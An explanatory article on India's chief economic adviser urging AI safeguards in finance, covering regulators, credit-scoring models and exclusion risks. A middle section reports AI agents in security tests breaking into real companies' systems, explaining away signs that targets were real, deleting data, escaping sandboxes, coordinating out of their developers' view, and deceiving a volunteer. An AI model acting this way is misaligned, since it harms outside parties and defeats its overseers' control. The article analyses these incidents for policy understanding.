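# The Indian chief economic adviser's call for AI safeguards in finance

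## What did India's chief economic adviser say, and what is his role?

On 7 August 2026, V. Anantha Nageswaran, Chief Economic Adviser to the Government of India, urged the country's financial sector to attend to the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI) before its risks become real. He was speaking in New Delhi at the third India International FinTech Festival, a conference that the industry chamber ASSOCHAM runs for policymakers, banks and fintech firms.

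Most parts of Indian finance already use AI. In *Governing the AI elephant*, Tandon (2026) describes banks using it to check credit and catch fraud, stock exchanges and brokers using it for surveillance and compliance, and fund managers using it for research. The digital systems around it are heavily used. In *India Fintech Hub* (2026), the news agency ANI puts India's monthly digital transactions at about 24 billion, and those on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment system, at 22 billion.

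### The remarks

Nageswaran spoke on the festival's second day, in a fireside chat with Gautam Aggarwal, who heads Mastercard's South Asia business. The mood was optimistic, and executives from Axis Bank, Mastercard, Paytm and Google had talked about bringing AI services to smaller towns and rural areas. At the event, ASSOCHAM and the consultancy KPMG released a report on AI as the future "intelligence layer" of Indian finance, summarised in Outlook Business' *AI could change how India pays, borrows and invests*. KPMG was also the festival's "knowledge partner", and its *3rd India International FinTech Festival* (2026) presents the event as a forum for discussion and networking; the government did not make policy there.

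He acknowledged AI's benefits, saying it would help fintech firms judge creditworthiness "far better" and flag risks and stress much earlier, according to IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026). Lenders assess credit before making a loan, when they have to predict whether an applicant will repay. Early warning comes afterwards, when a lender may see from a run of late payments or a shrinking account balance that a borrower is in trouble, early enough to change the terms. The press reports contain no figure or example from him for either use.

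His main point was that finance would not have the "luxury of time" to react to a risk after it had become a reality, which is when he said people generally start to attend to it. He was responding to a series of incidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves. The Pioneer's *Build AI safeguards before adoption* (2026) quotes him on agents from the AI developers Anthropic and Meta that had hacked other institutions' systems "without being prompted to do so". He does not seem to have explained why finance would have less time than other industries. Free Press Journal's *India Must Prioritise AI Safety In Finance Sector Before Risks Emerge* gives a reason, the possible effect on markets and consumers, but in the newspaper's words rather than his.

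He also put protecting what exists ahead of new gains, saying that amid the temptation of higher productivity, "we should not lose what we already have". He did not define what India already has, but IANS reasonably takes him to mean financial stability and existing safeguards. On that reading, his argument is that a firm should not risk a working system of payments and credit, which is worth a great deal, for a smaller and less certain gain from AI.

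The remark about human control is less clear than the headlines suggest. ANI's *India Needs Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (2026), the fullest account of the conversation, quotes him as saying that "humans in the loop have to be kept always safe". A human in the loop is a person who must approve what an AI system does, or who can stop it. Taken literally, this means that those people must be kept safe. ANI reports it as a call for humans to remain in the loop, which is almost certainly what he meant, but he did not say which decisions need a human or what that person should be able to do.

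AI must also not become "a tool or a filter for exclusion", he said. This risk comes with the benefit he had just described, since a score that helps a lender approve some applicants also helps it reject others, sometimes before any employee has looked at the application. For Nageswaran, inclusion means more than opening accounts. In Outlook Business' *Economic Growth Strongest, Most Sustainable Form of Financial Inclusion*, he asks whether finance helps people "move towards economic independence". He also warns there that indiscriminate lending ends in over-indebtedness, so his objection to exclusion does not mean that lenders should approve everyone.

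Finally, he said a proper cost-benefit analysis of AI will be possible only when the "current financial market bubble in AI deflates", according to Free Press Journal. This is in slight tension with his confidence about credit assessment. The two views are compatible, because a technology may do a particular job well while its value to the whole economy stays unclear, but his doubt should also apply to some degree to the lending gains.

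The rest of the conversation had little to do with AI. Nageswaran said that finance should follow the real economy, so the size of the fintech sector is a poor policy target. He also said that cross-border payments will grow mainly as trade between countries grows.

### How the reports differ

No official transcript appears to exist. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, posts its governor's speeches in full, as it did four days later with Malhotra's *Winning in the AI Era* (2026), an address to bankers in Mumbai. The adviser's remarks, however, came in an unscripted chat, and the main press reports do not mention a recording by ASSOCHAM. The record therefore consists of reporters' accounts, which differ in what they include.

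| Point | ANI | IANS | The Pioneer | Free Press Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better credit assessment, earlier warning | Paraphrased | Quoted | Absent | Quoted |
| No time to react later | Absent | Quoted | Quoted | Partly quoted |
| Protect what already exists | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted | Paraphrased |
| Humans in the loop | Quoted | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| No filter for exclusion | Quoted | Absent | Absent | Absent |
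| AI agents as the trigger | Absent | Paraphrased, no company named | Quoted, names Anthropic and Meta | Paraphrased, no company named |
| Wait for the market to cool before judging AI | Absent | Paraphrased | Absent | Quoted |

Only one agency reported two of his best-known points, on human control and on exclusion, and only one newspaper reported that he named Anthropic and Meta. The other accounts don't contradict these reports. The reports are all short, and each reporter had a different story in mind, so the absence of a remark from a report is weak evidence that he didn't make it.

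His exact wording is less certain. ANI quotes him on resisting the temptation of "technology gains", while IANS has "potential productivity gains" in what must be the same sentence. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that people ignore risks "until an after-day when it becomes a reality", which looks like an uncorrected transcription of speech. IANS also replaces "bubble" with the milder "enthusiasm". The difference matters for an economist in the finance ministry because a bubble implies that prices are too high and will fall.

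The accounts also differ on the order he recommended. The Pioneer reports that he told institutions to strengthen their security first and use AI at scale afterwards, and its headline puts safeguards before adoption. The headline of Rishabh Raj's report (2026) in the Hindi edition of *Business Standard* is milder, with the sector raising safety along with adoption. A bank following the stricter version would hold back its AI projects until its defences were ready, whereas the milder version would let it continue with both. His quoted words fit either version, since he asked for a focus on safety "right now" but no report quotes him telling a firm to delay or withdraw an AI system.

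The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has another version of the remarks in its database of AI incidents. Software wrote the entry, *India's Chief Economic Adviser Calls for Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (OECD, 2026), which classifies the speech as a "hazard" because nobody had confirmed a breach. That does not match The Pioneer's quotation, in which he says the hacking has already happened. Nor does it match news from the day before he spoke, when Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta had admitted its agents had gone rogue.

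### What the adviser can and cannot do

The Chief Economic Adviser is the finance ministry's senior economist and advises the government on matters such as growth, inflation and trade. The adviser also oversees the Economic Survey, an annual review of the economy that the government presents to Parliament shortly before the budget. Nageswaran has held the post since January 2022.

The chief economic adviser has no regulatory power. He cannot license, inspect or fine a bank, or order it to switch off an AI system, and a bank would break no rule by ignoring what he said on 7 August. He can, however, press his case with the finance minister, who can take a bill to Parliament, and make arguments in the Survey, where officials and investors will read them.

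He does not announce a rule, a budget or a deadline in any of the four main accounts. The closest he comes to an instruction is when he urges the private and public sectors to "up our game substantially for the next 20 years", and he was referring to climate and geopolitics as well as technology. Tandon, who works for a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, wrote eleven days later that the warning made sense because AI was moving faster than the rules. He then looked to the regulators to find out what firms should do.

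### Who regulates Indian finance

The finance ministry prepares financial legislation, manages the government's stakes in the state-owned banks, and can summon banks and officials to meetings. In April 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called in the commercial banks to discuss the threat from new AI models, as News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reports. Asianet Newsable's *AI threats* lists the guests: the ministry's top official for financial services, the head of the national cyber response team, the chief executives of the banks, and senior staff of the Reserve Bank and of NPCI, the company that operates UPI.

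The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has day-to-day authority over lending. It regulates banks, non-bank lenders (companies that make loans without a banking licence) and credit information companies, which collect repayment records and sell credit scores. A firm it supervises is called a "regulated entity". The RBI can issue binding directions to these firms, inspect them and fine them. By the time of the festival, it had a committee's August 2025 report on AI, but banks were not obliged to follow the recommendations.

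A fintech firm that lends its own money needs to register with the RBI as a non-bank lender. One that only writes scoring software or finds customers for a bank may have no licence, so the RBI has to oversee it mainly through the regulated firm that hires it. Tandon writes that regulators have made clear a bank cannot blame its AI vendor when customers are treated unfairly. This arrangement matters for the people Nageswaran worried about. He observed that fintech firms have limited capital and so make a difference in personal loans and in lending to small businesses and the self-employed, and many of those customers have irregular incomes that are hard to document.

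The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stock markets, brokers and mutual funds. In June 2025 it published a discussion paper proposing that firms tell customers when AI affects them directly and explain the tool's risks and limits, with lighter rules for AI used only internally. This was still a proposal when Tandon described it in August 2026. In May 2026 SEBI also issued an advisory on AI tools that search for security weaknesses, with working guidance on matters such as patching systems and monitoring vendors. The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI), which supervises insurers, was at an earlier stage. In June 2026 it set up a seven-member group to study AI adoption, ethics and the risks from the most advanced models.

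The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of the Ministry of Electronics and IT, deals with cyber incidents in every industry and is not a financial regulator. In finance, its role is to spot attacks and warn of them. webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CERT-In and the government's cybercrime centre alerted banks, non-bank lenders and fintech firms to a pattern of fraud through cyberattacks. The alert recommended stronger security and closer monitoring of transactions, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*.

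No single body is in charge of AI in Indian finance. A financial group that sells insurance, runs a mutual fund and lends money answers to three regulators, even if it uses the same software in all three businesses, and it gets warnings about attacks on that software from CERT-In. An appeal to "the financial sector" has no legal effect until each of these bodies turns it into specific requirements.

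### Models and agents

Nageswaran's remarks cover two different technologies. An AI model is a program that uses patterns learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a score, a forecast or a passage of text. A credit model might take an applicant's income, debts and repayment record and estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The model only supplies the estimate, and the lender decides what to do with it. If the estimate is 8% and the lender's cut-off is 5%, the lender refuses the loan or asks for a higher rate.

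Developers build an AI agent by giving a model a goal and access to tools, such as a web browser, a company's internal software or a payment system. The model chooses an action, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. An agent that handles late loan payments could read the borrower's account, write to the borrower, work out a new schedule and set up the debits. Agents are useful because nobody has to write down these steps in advance, but this also means an agent can take a step nobody asked for.

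The two can be hard to tell apart. When a lender connects a credit score directly to an automatic refusal, the model's output takes effect without a person reviewing it, although the system can still only accept or refuse. The ASSOCHAM and KPMG report forecasts more of both in India. It describes institutions moving from plain automation towards using AI for decisions and, according to Outlook Business, calls for standards for agents in particular.

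The benefits Nageswaran named, and the risk of exclusion, come chiefly from models that score people. A human in the loop can review a refusal by such a model, but with an agent must approve or halt each step, perhaps many of them in a minute. His evidence that the danger he warned of had already arrived came only from agents run by the companies that develop them, not from credit scoring.

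## Which AI incidents lay behind the warning?

The hacking that Nageswaran described took place during cybersecurity tests, which developers run before releasing a model to find out how much damage it could do in an attacker's hands. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". Developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version so that they can measure what the model can do without them. Testing this way is safe only if the model can reach only the machines built for the exercise. In 2026, several models reached computers that belonged to other people.

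### What was public on 7 August

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it announced that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test (OpenAI, 2026). By 5 August, its researchers had added that the models had helped each other through an internal message board without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026).

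OpenAI's news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three, the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise from Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the model that its environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

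The most harmful incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. Its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name, but Irregular had unknowingly given the company the name of a real website. In four runs, the model failed to find the user's name, came across the real company online and attacked it. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted a user's account. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and carried on.

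Claude Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, was also told to hack a fictional company. It published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers worldwide use. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to enter that company's database. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

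The third model was an unreleased research system. When it could no longer reach its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic had given the models false information about where they were, and they had acted on it.

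Meta confirmed on 5 August, two days before the fintech conference, that its model Muse Spark had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a test. Gold (2026) reported this for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which said this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. Much less is known about this case. Meta did not name the victim or describe the exercise, and promised a full account once it had the facts. The news site The Information reported that the model had made changes inside the victim's systems, but Meta had not confirmed this in August, according to ComplexDiscovery.

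On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

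Nageswaran therefore had good grounds for naming Anthropic and Meta, since both had publicly confirmed that their models entered other organisations' systems.

### What came out later

Five weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first conclusions when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

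Several experiments support the new verdict. Researchers took each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of these items as coming from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so in only three cases, or about 1%. The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

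In July, Anthropic had drawn some optimism from the research model's decision to stop, but that decision turned out to be partly luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it entered an outside party's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

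Newer models did much better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in roughly 30%, which is still high for behavior this harmful.

Google confirmed its own incidents on 18 September. In May, its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during another Irregular exercise, in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company with a real company's name. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had not meant the model to have internet access, and that the model stopped once it recognised the companies as real. It took no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google said that the companies had suffered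 no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Anthropic's first verdict was similar, but Google has published much less evidence for its own.

Google had known about the incidents since the end of July. It felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public record was therefore incomplete when Nageswaran spoke, and the missing cases would have strengthened his point.

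There were, however, fewer separate failures than disclosures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same flawed exercise, the one with the unlucky company name, and says that models from several developers went after the same website. Some of the companies' announcements may therefore concern the same victim. Irregular's explanation does not cover every incident, because Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different scenarios, and the OpenAI and British cases were unrelated to that exercise.

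How often the behaviour occurs depends heavily on the model and the test. Irregular puts it at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. In AISI's exercise, where the internet was open and the task very hard, it occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model.

### Were the agents prompted?

Nageswaran said that the agents had hacked other institutions "without being prompted to do so". This is true in the narrowest sense, that no one told any of these models to attack the organisations they entered. Irregular writes that models targeted the real website "despite receiving no such instructions".

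However, people had told the models to hack. Anthropic pointed out in July that a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack an outside system. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* goes further, arguing that neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic break-ins would have happened without prompting. That is right, but it doesn't explain why some models continued after recognising that the target was real.

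| Model and tester | Internet access | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Accidental | Recognised it and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Accidental | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Research model, Anthropic | Accidental | Stopped, after breaking in |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Accidental | Hardly considered the question |
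| Muse Spark, Meta | Accidental | Not stated |
| Gemini, Google | Accidental | Stopped, after breaking in |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Deliberate | Unclear what the agents took to be real |
| Several models, OpenAI | Blocked, but the models broke out | At least one noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised; the intrusion went on |

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model interacted with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct note from the operator. Part of the failure was therefore that nobody had written down which systems were off limits. AISI likewise had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

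Two incidents best fit the adviser's description, though he is not reported to have mentioned either. In the first, OpenAI's models had no internet connection and found their own way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls the episode a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". In the second, a British test, agents whose task was to solve a puzzle on a simulated network deceived people "without specific prompting", in AISI's words. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term fits because a genie grants a wish in a way that the person who made it did not want.

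His claim is accurate about the victims but misleading about the hacking. Engineers had told the models to break into a target, with the usual safeguards off, and the models broke into the wrong one. Someone who heard only his sentence might think an office assistant had started hacking on its own. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack.

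### Claude Mythos

Financial authorities had been worrying about a related but different danger since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier member of the Mythos family. They were concerned about what people could do with such a model. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had described it as so "strikingly capable" at hacking and security work that the company could release it only to a small group of trusted organisations. The group, called Project Glasswing, includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start by limiting access.

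Independent tests supported the claim about Claude Mythos's abilities. In May, AISI tested a newer version on two simulated networks, each of which requires many steps to take over. The model completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

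Finance officials understandably reacted in Washington and at the meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An intruder in a bank can steal money directly, and a bank cannot shut down its payment systems while engineers repair them. If a model shortens the time needed to find a flaw from months to hours, the bank may have to repair it faster than its procedures allow. In May, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate the most powerful models of Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, although the announcement later disappeared from its website. The Indian finance minister's meeting with the banks in April was part of the same reaction.

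The Pioneer gives a different explanation in its report on Nageswaran's remarks. It writes that the concerns in April arose because Mythos Preview had accessed data "in an unauthorised manner", putting financial services at risk around the world. This appears to be wrong. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, and none of the four break-ins it has disclosed involved Mythos Preview. The closest support is a remark in Anthropic's September assessment that Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly, for example by searching for users' login details, but Anthropic doesn't connect this with any outside company or with finance. Anthropic's search for incidents mainly covered testing and training, so it could have missed an incident that happened while a customer was using the model.

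Other press reports describe people gaining access to Mythos without permission, and the newspaper probably reversed the story. It may also have confused Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, whose break-in had been in the news for a week when the article appeared.

### What this means for banks

No published account of these incidents names a financial firm as a victim. Hugging Face is a technology company, and Anthropic describes one of the organisations that Mythos 5 affected as a security company. Most of the others are anonymous and could include a financial firm, but nothing suggests it. Of the models, Mythos 5 came closest to finance when it needed a phone number to register an account and had no money to buy one. It tried to use login details for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed at both.

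The break-ins in the Irregular exercises are also weak evidence of how well a bank would withstand an attack. Irregular writes that the website in its flawed exercise lacked several common security practices, and that most leading models could easily exploit it. A large bank should be a much harder target, though a small fintech firm or a bank's software supplier may not be. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws, against which ordinary good practice offers less protection.

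A bank that buys AI from a vendor could more easily repeat the testers' mistake. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about whether the machines were online, and neither checked. An unnamed source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Banks and their vendors can similarly misunderstand each other about which accounts an agent can reach.

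There is also some evidence that the underlying faults appear in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic mentions a business simulation in which another of its models, Claude Fable 5, found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

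## How is AI used in Indian lending, and whom could it exclude?

AI has reached most parts of Indian finance, but in early 2025 most firms did not use it. The broadest count is in the August 2025 report of the RBI committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (the FREE-AI report). Between February and May 2025, the RBI's supervision department surveyed 612 of the firms it oversees, including banks, non-bank lenders and companies that buy bad loans. Together they hold close to 90% of the sector's assets. Of the 612 firms, 127 (20.8%) were using or developing AI.

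This figure overstates adoption in one way, because the survey counted firms that were still building their only AI system. Many of the systems were also simple programs that follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, which some people would not call AI. But the survey gave a small co-operative the same weight as a national bank. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used AI, while fewer than 10% of the medium-sized ones and 27% of 171 non-bank lenders did. Large banks were further along in adopting AI and have most of the customers, so the share of borrowers whose lender uses AI is probably well above a fifth.

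The 127 firms had 583 AI applications in use or under development. Customer support accounted for 15.6% of them, credit underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) for 13.7%, sales and marketing for 11.8% and cybersecurity for 10.6%. About 80 applications were therefore in underwriting, but fewer than that score people, because some only read documents. The RBI committee describes all four areas as typically lower-risk. This is hard to accept for underwriting, and the committee's report elsewhere lists credit approvals among the "high-stakes" uses of AI.

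The RBI's fintech department ran a longer survey of 76 banks, non-bank lenders, fintech firms and technology companies, then interviewed technology or digital chiefs at 55 of them. Two-thirds were exploring generative AI, which produces text or images, but mostly in experiments such as chatbots for their own staff. They were reluctant to use it with customers because of sensitive data, possible bias and the difficulty of explaining its output. The report says 68 firms, or 85%, favoured a regulatory framework, although 68 out of 76 would be 89%.

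Few of the 127 adopters had basic safeguards:

| Safeguard | Share of adopters |
|---|---|
| Retrained models periodically | 37% |
| Tested for bias and fairness, but only during development | 35% |
| Kept a human in the loop | 28% |
| Watched for drift (a model losing accuracy as conditions change) | 21% |
| Kept audit logs | 18% |
| Used tools that explain a model's output | 15% |
| Audited regularly | 14% |
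| Monitored performance in real time | 14% |
| Had a protocol for reducing bias | 10% |

These shares cover every kind of AI application, and a marketing tool needs less supervision than a credit model. But only about one adopter in seven monitored its systems in real time, and a lender that stops testing for bias at launch will miss any problem that appears when it starts serving new kinds of customers.

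### What changed in 2026

No sector-wide count has replaced these numbers. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, which Nageswaran oversees, put adoption at 21%, according to TelecomLive's *AI adoption in Indian financial services still nascent*. The Economic Survey credited RBI surveys, so this is almost certainly the 2025 figure again.

Large lenders have since gone further with AI. Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) describes a survey by Zeta, a banking technology company, of 40 senior executives at 18 major banks and non-bank lenders. Seven in ten chief data officers said their banks used AI "actively", and 30% had reached large-scale use. These results can't be compared with the RBI's 20.8%, because Zeta sells technology to banks and surveyed only big lenders, and the chief data officers were only some of the 40 respondents. More usefully,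 the survey found that AI was concentrated in tasks that staff can easily review, such as customer support, fraud detection and document handling, and was used much less for decisions with serious consequences.

AI use in underwriting may be catching up with other uses, though the two reports that suggest this give no figures. In May 2026, Kelkar wrote in *Tech edge* that state-owned banks were rapidly introducing AI to sign up customers and assess business loans. Shirish Chandra Murmu, a deputy governor of the RBI, said in September that non-bank lenders were increasingly adopting algorithmic credit scoring and lending against cash flows, according to Times of Oman's *RBI Deputy Governor urges lenders to use AI, ML* (2026).

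The RBI also supplies an AI tool. RBIH (2025), the central bank's innovation hub, describes MuleHunter.ai as a model that finds "mule accounts", which fraudsters use to move stolen money, often without the owners' knowledge. By November 2025 it was detecting about 20,000 of these accounts a month and close to 20 banks were using it, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor*. *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (Rediff, 2026) reports that the finance ministry's top official for financial services urged banks to adopt it in April 2026. MuleHunter does not decide who gets a loan, but a fraud model can still exclude people if a bank freezes an honest customer's account because the payments look odd. The monthly total counts flagged accounts and does not show how many belonged to honest customers.

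### How a model scores a borrower

Developers train a credit model on past loans. They might take 100,000 loans and record what the lender knew about each borrower when they applied and whether the borrower later defaulted. Default often means falling 90 days behind on payments within a year or two.

Lenders learn about an applicant partly from a credit bureau's file, and also from income, collateral and, for a business, its accounts. Newer inputs are called "alternative data". In *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, a speech given twelve days after Nageswaran's, Murmu (2026) listed cash flows, tax filings, utility payments, online shopping records, mobile phone use, and farm and satellite data. He also imagined a lender using a recording of a woman describing her business in the language she is most comfortable with. Cash flows are perhaps the easiest of these to interpret.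 Twelve months of bank statements show how much money comes in, how regularly, and how low the balance falls before the next payment arrives, even for an applicant who has never borrowed.

The software then looks for the combination of inputs that best separates the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each input a weight and adds everything up to a total, *z*. It turns the total into a probability of default, *p*:

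*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

An applicant with a total of −3 has a predicted default risk of about 5%. If a recent missed payment adds 1 to the total, the risk rises to about 12%. Newer machine-learning methods, such as large collections of decision trees, can also learn that one input's effect on the predicted risk depends on another input. Irregular deposits may be a warning sign for a salaried clerk but normal for a vegetable seller. A logistic regression captures this only if its developers add it by hand.

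Before using the model, the developers test it on loans that were not in its training data. A standard measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect model scores 100%.

Finally, the lender makes a business decision about where to set the cut-off. Suppose it earns ₹5,000 on a repaid loan and loses ₹45,000 on a default. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 5,000 is greater than *p* × 45,000, which is true when *p* is below 10%. A cautious lender might stop at 8% to leave room for error. An applicant at 7.9% then gets the loan and one at 8.1% does not, though the model's risk estimates for them are nearly the same.

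### Early warning

The second use Nageswaran praised applies a similar model to existing borrowers. Every month, the lender gives the model new data on each of them. Besides late payments and account balances, the data may show a card close to its limit, new loans from other lenders or, for a shop, falling sales in its tax filings. The model estimates the chance of default over, say, the next six months, and the lender contacts the borrowers with the highest risk. Malhotra sees this as a way to find and counsel people before they default, rather than only recover the money afterwards.

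Early warning should be the easier of the two tasks, because the lender has watched the borrower for months and often holds their bank account. It will still raise many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 borrowers are going to default, a good model might catch 140 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people. Only 22% of its 630 alerts would be right. False alarms do little harm if the lender responds with a phone call and an offer to reschedule. If it cuts credit limits instead, it reduces credit for 490 people who were managing, and perhaps pushes some of them into default.

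The success of these alerts is also hard to measure. When a call helps a borrower recover, the alert looks like a false alarm because no default followed. A lender can test whether the calls help by leaving a random group of flagged borrowers uncontacted and comparing them with those it called, though it may be reluctant to do so.

Indian lenders seem to have room to use AI more to detect stress early. In September, Murmu told non-bank lenders that they should do this because their lending was growing quickly, Times of Oman reports.

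### How good borrowers get turned away

Lenders have always rejected some people who would have repaid. The concern is that AI may do this on a larger scale, and more often to people who already have little access to credit. India has many such people. In September 2025, Deputy Governor Rao said that only 25% of adults had formal access to institutional credit, according to Stocktwits' *AI to drive next credit revolution*.

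Many of the rest are thin-file borrowers, people with little or no formal credit history. When a model has almost no information about an applicant, its best estimate is close to the average for similar people. Suppose 10% of thin-file applicants would default and the lender's cut-off is 8%. A model that cannot distinguish between them will estimate each applicant's risk at about 10%, and all of them will be rejected, although nine in ten would have repaid. Murmu argued that lenders should not mistake missing information for adverse information. He is right, but the advice wouldn't save these applicants, because the estimate is an accurate average that doesn't treat missing information as adverse, and the model has no way to identify those who would repay.

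Murmu's example shows that such means can exist. More than three decades ago, a state development bank linked about 500 self-help groups to the banking system. Their members had no credit history, little collateral and hardly any proof of income, yet they repaid well, and the programme now covers almost 100 million households. He concludes that the relevant information already existed in the members' savings habits and in what they knew about each other. However, the members were also answerable to one another, which gave them a reason to repay. An app that scores borrowers individually can observe their savings, but it can't make them answerable to one another.

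A model can also misjudge people who do not resemble those in its training data. If most past borrowers were salaried men in cities, the model will suit them best. A farmer paid twice a year may look like someone who has lost his job. Murmu warned that performance in familiar settings may not carry over to new kinds of customer, and that a model that does well overall can still fail "a small but already vulnerable group". Such a failure is easy to miss because a group that makes up one in twenty applicants barely affects the average.

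Prejudice in past lending decisions is another source of error. If branch managers used to refuse people from certain communities, or gave them loans on worse terms, the lending data will reflect it. Deputy Governor Swaminathan warned that a model may reproduce distortions in its data while appearing objective (Business Today, 2026). Malhotra named geography, occupation and community as likely grounds for bias.

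A model that never sees caste or religion can often infer them from a surname, a postal code and an occupation, so deleting the sensitive columns does not solve this. The make of a phone is a clue to wealth. Property records and phone contracts in a husband's name make his wife look poorer and less established than she is. Language, crops and the quality of the mobile network all reflect region. Each of these inputs may help predict repayment, which is why a developer would want to keep it, but each may also carry over a disadvantage unrelated to the applicant's own reliability. The only way to tell is to compare error rates between groups. That requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, so a lender that avoids recording caste in order to be fair cannot check whether it is. The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, published in draft in June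 2026, addresses the treatment of customers.

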